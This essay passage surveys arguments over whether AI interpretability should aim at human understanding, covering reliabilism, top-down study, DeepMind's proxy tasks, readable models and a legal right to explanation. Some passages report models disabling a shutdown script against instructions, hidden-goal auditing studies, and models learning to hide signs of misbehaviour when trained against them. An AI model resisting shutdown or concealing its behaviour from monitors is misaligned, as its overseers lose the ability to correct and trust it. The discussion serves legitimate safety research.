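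Many claims that matter for safety are harder to check. An AI interpreter might offer a proof that a model will never deceive people, or it might only report that it looked everywhere and found no deception. With only the report, people would have to judge how well it had searched, and would again have to trust the interpreter.

Even a complete check may leave people without understanding. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. In 2005 Georges Gonthier confirmed the theorem with a program that checks every logical step. Mathematicians can be about as sure of the theorem as of anything in their subject, but the proof disappointed many of them because it didn't help them see *why* four colours are enough.

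## Should human understanding be the aim?

Mathematicians rely on the four-colour theorem all the same, and a safety team would welcome that much certainty about any property of a large language model. Nobody can yet provide that certainty or a full understanding of the model, so researchers have to choose what to work towards. Some think human understanding is only one way to reach another goal, and often a slow one.

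### Solving the underlying problem directly

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that the field treats interpretability as the goal, when people usually want it as a means to something else, such as a justified or non-discriminatory decision. They can often get this without interpreting the model. For example, a bank can check whether its lending model discriminates against women by comparing its decisions on men and women with similar finances. Studying the weights would take much longer and might miss the problem, because a model can discriminate through a combination of factors that look harmless individually. Krishnan also argues that "interpretable" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can check whether a technique achieves it.

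Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, make a similar argument about medicine. They consider an algorithm A that classifies skin cancers and a second program P that is supposed to make A transparent, perhaps by relating the size, shape and colour of a mole to the diagnosis. A doctor looking at P's heatmap has no reason yet to believe it shows how A works. P may be biased too, or leave out something important, and a third program to explain P would raise the same problem.

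Durán and Jongsma would base trust on reliability instead, a view they call *computational reliabilism*. A doctor can justifiably believe an algorithm's result if the algorithm is reliably correct. The evidence for this comes from outside the algorithm, and includes tests of the program, checks that small changes don't disrupt it, its record in earlier use and the judgement of experts. Doctors already prescribe lithium on much the same basis.

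As with AI interpreters, the regress from one program to the next stops once people can test an explanation directly. For instance, they can change the mole's colour in the image and see whether A responds as P's account predicts.

Durán and Jongsma add that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for acting on a result. An accurate forecast that a treatment will prolong a patient's life doesn't settle whether the patient wants it. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of this compelling but still see reasons for fear. They mention the common complaints that black boxes prevent accountability and make bias harder to detect. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma say that the reviewers' most common worries included worries about the merits of reliabilism as an alternative to transparency.

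A model's good record can hide errors in what it has learned. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a case from the 1990s in which researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network did best. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it ranked the one who died as the higher risk 86% of the time, compared with 77% for a simple model that adds up weighted factors. But another model, which produced readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying.

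The rule was true of the data because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved many of them. If a hospital had followed the rule and sent such patients home, they would have lost the care that made the rule true. The neural network had probably learned the same pattern from the same records, so the researchers judged it too risky and chose the simple model.

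More tests on patients from the same hospitals would only have confirmed the network's accuracy. Krishnan could reply, correctly, that the doctors didn't need to understand the network to find the fault, since they could have given it the same patient with and without asthma and compared the answers. But they would have had to think of asthma first, and they thought of it because of the readable rules.

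In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote sensibly limits the dispute. He treats opacity in medical AI as a problem only so far as it may undermine two purposes: making sure that a model works beyond the data it learned from, which the asthma rule threatened, and helping clinicians and machines make good decisions together.

### Studying the system from the top down

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott also think people can make AI safer without knowing its mechanisms, partly because they expect the search for mechanisms to fail. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they argue that neural networks are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly and the interesting behaviour appears only at a larger scale. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking individual molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron.

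Their strongest argument is that a paragraph is too short to explain a leading model fully. The model's weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to be about a billion times smaller than the model. If such a compression were possible, they suggest, people could presumably have built a far smaller model. An explanation can leave things out, but it will first lose the rare cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, and those are often the dangerous ones.

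Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record up to May 2025. Some heatmap methods gave nearly the same picture after researchers replaced parts of the network with random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but in a different collection of texts it responded most strongly to another kind. After months of work on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight model, researchers at DeepMind found a group of components for one task, but these explained less when the task's format changed slightly.

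They recommend starting with patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called *representation engineering*. This approach includes steering, and Anthropic's later success in steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 is evidence for their advice.

The argument from length works against explaining a whole model in a paragraph, but it is much weaker against explanations of how a model is organised. A library's books fill a building, but its shelving system takes only a page to explain, and someone who knows the system can find any book. Much of a language model may likewise consist of stored facts, which a person could look up when needed. It is an open question whether the rest is organised so simply.

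The argument from rare cases also applies to the top-down approach. A pattern of activity that represents honesty, for example, is also a summary, and it may fail in the unusual situation that matters. The two approaches could work together, as they did in the study of gases. Boyle found his law in the seventeenth century by measuring pressure and volume, long before there was a good theory of molecules. Molecular theory later explained why the law fails when a gas is very dense. Studying AI from the top down may well find regularities faster, but people may still need to understand the mechanism to learn when those regularities fail.

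### Settling for useful, partial understanding

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has also given up on understanding everything, but it still works with models' internals. Lewis Smith, Neel Nanda and their colleagues announced the change in December 2025. Since then, the team has chosen problems that matter for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can, and has measured its progress on *proxy tasks*.

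A proxy task is an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards a more distant goal, which the team calls a North Star. If the North Star is to stop future models from acting differently during tests, a good proxy task is to suppress this behaviour in a current model that shows it. If success on the task wouldn't make researchers more confident that they are approaching the goal, they should choose another task.

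Some proxy tasks are themselves tests of understanding. In one study, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that most of the teams succeeded. On one team with a sparse autoencoder, the member in New York finished before his colleagues on the Pacific coast started work.

The team changed course partly because of its experience with sparse autoencoders, which it spent much of 2024 improving. It judged them by how accurately they could reconstruct a model's activations from a few features. The accuracy rose, but nobody could say what level was good enough or what people would be able to do once they reached it. The researchers learned more in less time from practical tasks, on which the autoencoders often did worse than simpler methods.

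They also list technical obstacles. When researchers switch off part of a network, other parts may compensate (self-repair), so the experiment understates what the disabled part did. Current models also write long chains of thought, call other programs and respond to the results, so a complete explanation would have to cover much more than one pass through the network. They suspect that networks combine some clear structure with a long tail of messy rules of thumb, and that nearly all the field's successes concern the clear structure.

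Nanda once hoped researchers could understand so much of a model that no unexplained part would be big enough to hide deception, but he no longer expects this. He told 80,000 Hours that he doesn't expect any other method to guarantee a model's honesty either, and compared demanding such a guarantee to asking for proof that a particular person will never betray you.

The team recommends trying the simplest methods first. In one investigation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems on a computer that was due to shut down before Gemini had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused about whether the problems or the shutdown came first. When they added to the prompt that the shutdown took priority over everything,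 Gemini always complied, so they didn't need to look inside the network. The explanation may not hold for every model, since Palisade Research, a non-profit, found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same clarification.

Working towards measurable tasks favours research whose use people can already see, but some of the most valuable research had no visible use when it began. Newton and Darwin could hardly have named a proxy task for their theories. Nanda's own well-supported account of modular addition is an example from interpretability. It came from studying a toy model, and the team now advises against starting with such models unless there is a convincing link to a practical goal. The team also suggests giving open-ended exploration about two weeks before looking for a task that would confirm the findings.

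Smith, Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected research may produce more of the biggest breakthroughs, and they want some people to keep doing it. But they think too many researchers already choose it because they enjoy it most. The disagreement is therefore largely about how to divide a few hundred researchers between undirected and more directed work, and the answer depends on how soon dangerous systems will arrive. The team gives particular weight to work that could produce useful results in two to five years.

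A proxy task can also stop being a good proxy. Smith, Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches a lying model only when the model represents something like "I should lie now". It would score very well on a test full of such cases but miss a more careful liar. They tell researchers to keep looking for such failures, but *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of their proposal, objects that they never explain how anyone would notice them. This objection applies to lie detection, where the failures that matter most are lies that nobody has caught.

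### Trying to understand everything

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks the field should keep trying for full understanding. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) compares two ways of debugging a program. A programmer can print a few values and guess what happened in between, or use a debugger to stop the program and inspect everything. Programmers who switch to a debugger often discover that several of their assumptions were wrong, including some they didn't know they were making. Gao expects full understanding to reveal similar mistakes when researchers try to tell whether a model is scheming or only appears to be.

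He also argues that knowledge of a mechanism stays useful longer. Someone who fixes a program by changing settings until it works doesn't know when it will break again. Future AI systems will probably differ a lot from current ones, and a safety method is more likely to carry over to them, or at least to fail with some warning, if people know why it works.

Another reason to aim for human understanding came up in the discussion of Gao's essay. If developers find a sign of bad behaviour inside a model and train the model until the sign goes away, they may teach it to hide the sign and keep the behaviour. People who understand where the behaviour comes from have a better chance of correcting the cause.

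Gao agrees with the DeepMind team that a field needs ways to measure progress, and thinks that ambitious research has them. One is to replace neurons' activations with values simulated from their labels, as Tigges and colleagues later did. Another, *causal scrubbing*, tests an explanation of a circuit by swapping in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap makes no difference. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before.

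Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures researchers can devise, so they use weaker measures. Gao still sees rapid progress. In 2022 researchers explained how a small language model finishes sentences like the one in which Kristi gives away the mango. Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads, which move information between words, with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. By 2025 Gao's team could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison favours the newer work, because his team trained special models that were easier to interpret.

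It isn't clear what full understanding would mean. One commenter on the essay takes it to mean that a person could answer any question about the system without asking another system. But AI systems absorb more detail from the world than any person could hold. Having plenty of time for each question doesn't solve this, because to be certain of an answer, the person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the model that might change it. If researchers settle for answers that are probably right, the commenter sees little reason to call the project ambitious and the DeepMind approach pragmatic.

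This objection is a strong reason to doubt that anyone will achieve full understanding, which Gao himself says may be impossible, but a weaker reason not to aim for it. Researchers who aim for a complete account of a small model will at least learn which parts they can't explain, while researchers who stop once a task is done may not.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known argument that interpretability is urgent in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He wrote that developers' ignorance of how their systems work is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" (quoted in Chicago Booth's *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box?*). He hoped for something like a brain scan for AI that would reveal a model's tendencies to lie or seek power before its release. He thought this was likely within five to ten years, but that very powerful AI might come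 sooner. He set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027.

Building the equivalent of a brain scan for AI is a more modest goal than Gao's, since a doctor can find a tumour without knowing how the brain thinks. AI Frontiers uses the same comparison to argue against Amodei, on the grounds that a scan shows activity in whole regions and can't follow a thought from neuron to neuron. But radiologists can recognise a tumour only because pathologists have examined thousands of them after surgery. Nobody has a comparable collection of confirmed cases of AI scheming, so researchers practise on models they have trained to misbehave, and can't be sure that a real case would look the same.

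### Building models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that courts and hospitals should use models that are understandable from the start, rather than explain black boxes afterward. An explanation can't match a black box exactly, because if it did, it could replace the black box. If an explanation agrees with a model on 90% of cases, it wrongly describes the model's decisions for about 100 of every 1,000 defendants, and nobody knows which ones.

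Rudin denies that people usually have to give up accuracy in return. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that some American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. It can draw on more than a hundred pieces of information, and its method is a trade secret. Rudin and colleagues produced a model that predicts an arrest within two years if any of these is true:

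- the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20
- the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences
- the defendant has more than three previous offences.

The short model was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from one county in Florida. A defendant can check it in a few seconds and point out if the court has miscounted the offences. With a hundred inputs and a secret formula, an error in one input could easily go unnoticed. Anyone can also see that the short model treats young men more harshly than young women, and argue about whether a court should do that.

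But people don't always make good use of a clear model. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments, participants who could see how a model priced apartments were worse at correcting a big mistake it made. Rudin's example also works because its inputs, such as a count of previous offences, are already meaningful. The brightness of one pixel in an X-ray would not be useful in a rule.

*Concept bottleneck models* are an attempt to get round this. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues described them in 2020. A network first looks at a knee X-ray and scores ten features that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint. A second, smaller part then estimates how severe the arthritis is from those ten scores alone:

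X-ray → ten concept scores → severity

If a doctor sees that a concept bottleneck model has missed a bone spur, she can correct the model's score for that concept and get a new estimate. These models were about as accurate as ordinary networks on knee X-rays and photographs of birds. But they need training images that people have already labeled with the concepts, and they can use only the information those concepts capture, so applying this approach to AlphaZero would lose most of what makes it interesting.

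The scores may also not mean what their names suggest. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that a network can use small differences between scores, such as 0.61 and 0.63 for bone spurs, to pass on unrelated information that helps with the final answer. A doctor who reads both scores as "probably a bone spur" would miss part of the reason for the estimate.

In 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make language models readable without choosing the concepts in advance. They trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. One of these models has to close a quotation in Python code with the same mark that opened it, single or double. In an early layer, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening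 mark and the second to copy its type to the end. A person can follow the whole circuit, and the researchers checked it by deleting everything else.

Gao and colleagues estimate that models built to be readable need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of the same ability. At that rate, a training run that now costs $100 million would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion. They also found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The statistician Bryon Aragam, quoted by Chicago Booth, is sure that people can make a network as big and deep as they like and still make it interpretable from the beginning. But the DeepMind team sees no sign that any such technique will become cheap enough for the leading models.

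Rudin's advice is hard to fault for a court that has a few dozen meaningful facts about each defendant, and anyone who wants to use a more obscure model there should have to justify it. Nobody can yet follow her advice for systems that write programs or hold conversations. Readable models may still help with these systems if they show researchers what to look for in ordinary models, which is how Gao hopes to use them.

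### A right to reasons

These arguments all treat understanding as a means to better or safer systems. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people subject to a decision can be entitled to an explanation for their own sake. She bases the right on an interest in *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to look after one's own interests when dealing with a powerful institution.

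Someone who knows a lender's rules can plan ahead, perhaps by paying off a debt before applying. After a refusal, they can tell whether to correct a mistake, wait until their income rises or complain that the rule is unfair. Without an explanation, they can do none of this sensibly. Vredenburgh therefore thinks that people need to know which rules led to a decision and what is supposed to justify those rules. They need this even when the lender is accurate, because if it is right 99% of the time, the applicants it misjudges still have no way of knowing that it was wrong about them.

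An institution could serve part of this interest without explaining anything. A bank could have a person reconsider each refusal from scratch, which would correct many errors without revealing why the model made them. Such reviews might help applicants more than an explanation they can't use. But applicants will find it hard to argue a case without knowing what went wrong, and a reviewer who sees only the cases that people think worth contesting may never learn that the rule itself is bad.

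Critics can also ask why machines should meet a standard that people often miss. The shoppers who compared stockings gave reasons that probably had nothing to do with their choice, and a human loan officer may do the same. This is a fair reason to be cautious about loan officers' explanations, but the applicant still has an interest in getting a true one. A bank can also test a model on altered applications far more easily than it can test an employee.

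In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what existing law requires, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a ten-euro-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her finances as too weak. European data protection law entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but the credit company had not given her enough to understand the result.

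The court ruled that such a company must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company says the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to a court or regulator, which weighs the two sides' interests.

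In European law, as in Steven Weinberg's example of the glass of water, a complete record isn't an explanation. The ruling requires an account that is both faithful and easy to follow, and many post-hoc methods can't provide both.

The kind of answer the judges suggested is easier to provide. Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed it in 2017 as a way to explain decisions without examining the model's inner workings. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. Anyone with access to the model can check this by running it again with the higher figure. But several changes might have got her the loan, and the bank chooses which one to mention. The applicant also isn't told why £45,000 is a fair requirement, so the answer meets only half of Vredenburgh's demand.

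### Who needs which explanation?

A circuit diagram wouldn't have helped the woman in Austria, and an engineer couldn't use the answer the judges had in mind to repair the credit model. In *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2021), the philosopher Carlos Zednik uses David Marr's levels of analysis to sort out such cases. People who operate a system or live with its decisions mostly want to know *what* it does and *why* that is appropriate, which are questions at the computational level. The developers who have to fix or improve it also need to know *how* it gets from input to output, at the algorithmic level, and *where* in the network each step takes place.

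A loan applicant assessed by a credit model needs to know which facts about her counted and whether they were correct. A regulator needs to know how the model treats thousands of applicants, and whether the facts it uses are really related to repaying a loan or only stand in for something like ethnicity. An engineer who has to remove such a stand-in needs to find what represents it inside the network, because deleting one input may leave others that reveal the same thing. None of these explanations can substitute for the others, so a method that works badly for one of these people may suit another.

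Zednik's approach also narrows the dispute about aims. Krishnan, like Durán and Jongsma, is most convincing about tools that people can test in the conditions where they will use them, and Gao about future systems whose important behaviour people can't test. Vredenburgh's argument applies even if engineers have solved every technical problem, because it concerns what the applicant can do. An AI interpreter might find a fault or produce a proof on people's behalf, but it can't make the applicant understand her own case unless she takes part.

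| Purpose | Understanding needed | Must a person have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Using a tool in familiar, well-tested conditions | How reliable it is, and where its record stops applying | Someone must be able to judge the evidence, but needn't know the mechanism |
| Finding and fixing a fault | What causes the fault | No, if people can test the repair thoroughly |
| Relying on a system in situations nobody can test | The mechanism, including how its parts work together | Not all of it, if people can check a proof and know what the proof covers |
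| Contesting a decision | Which facts counted, and what would have changed the result | Yes, the person affected or someone acting for them |
| Deciding whether a rule is fair | What the rule is, and what justifies it | Yes, the people who answer for it |
| Learning about the world from a model | The model's concepts, and the evidence that they fit the world | Yes, if the aim is for people to know more |
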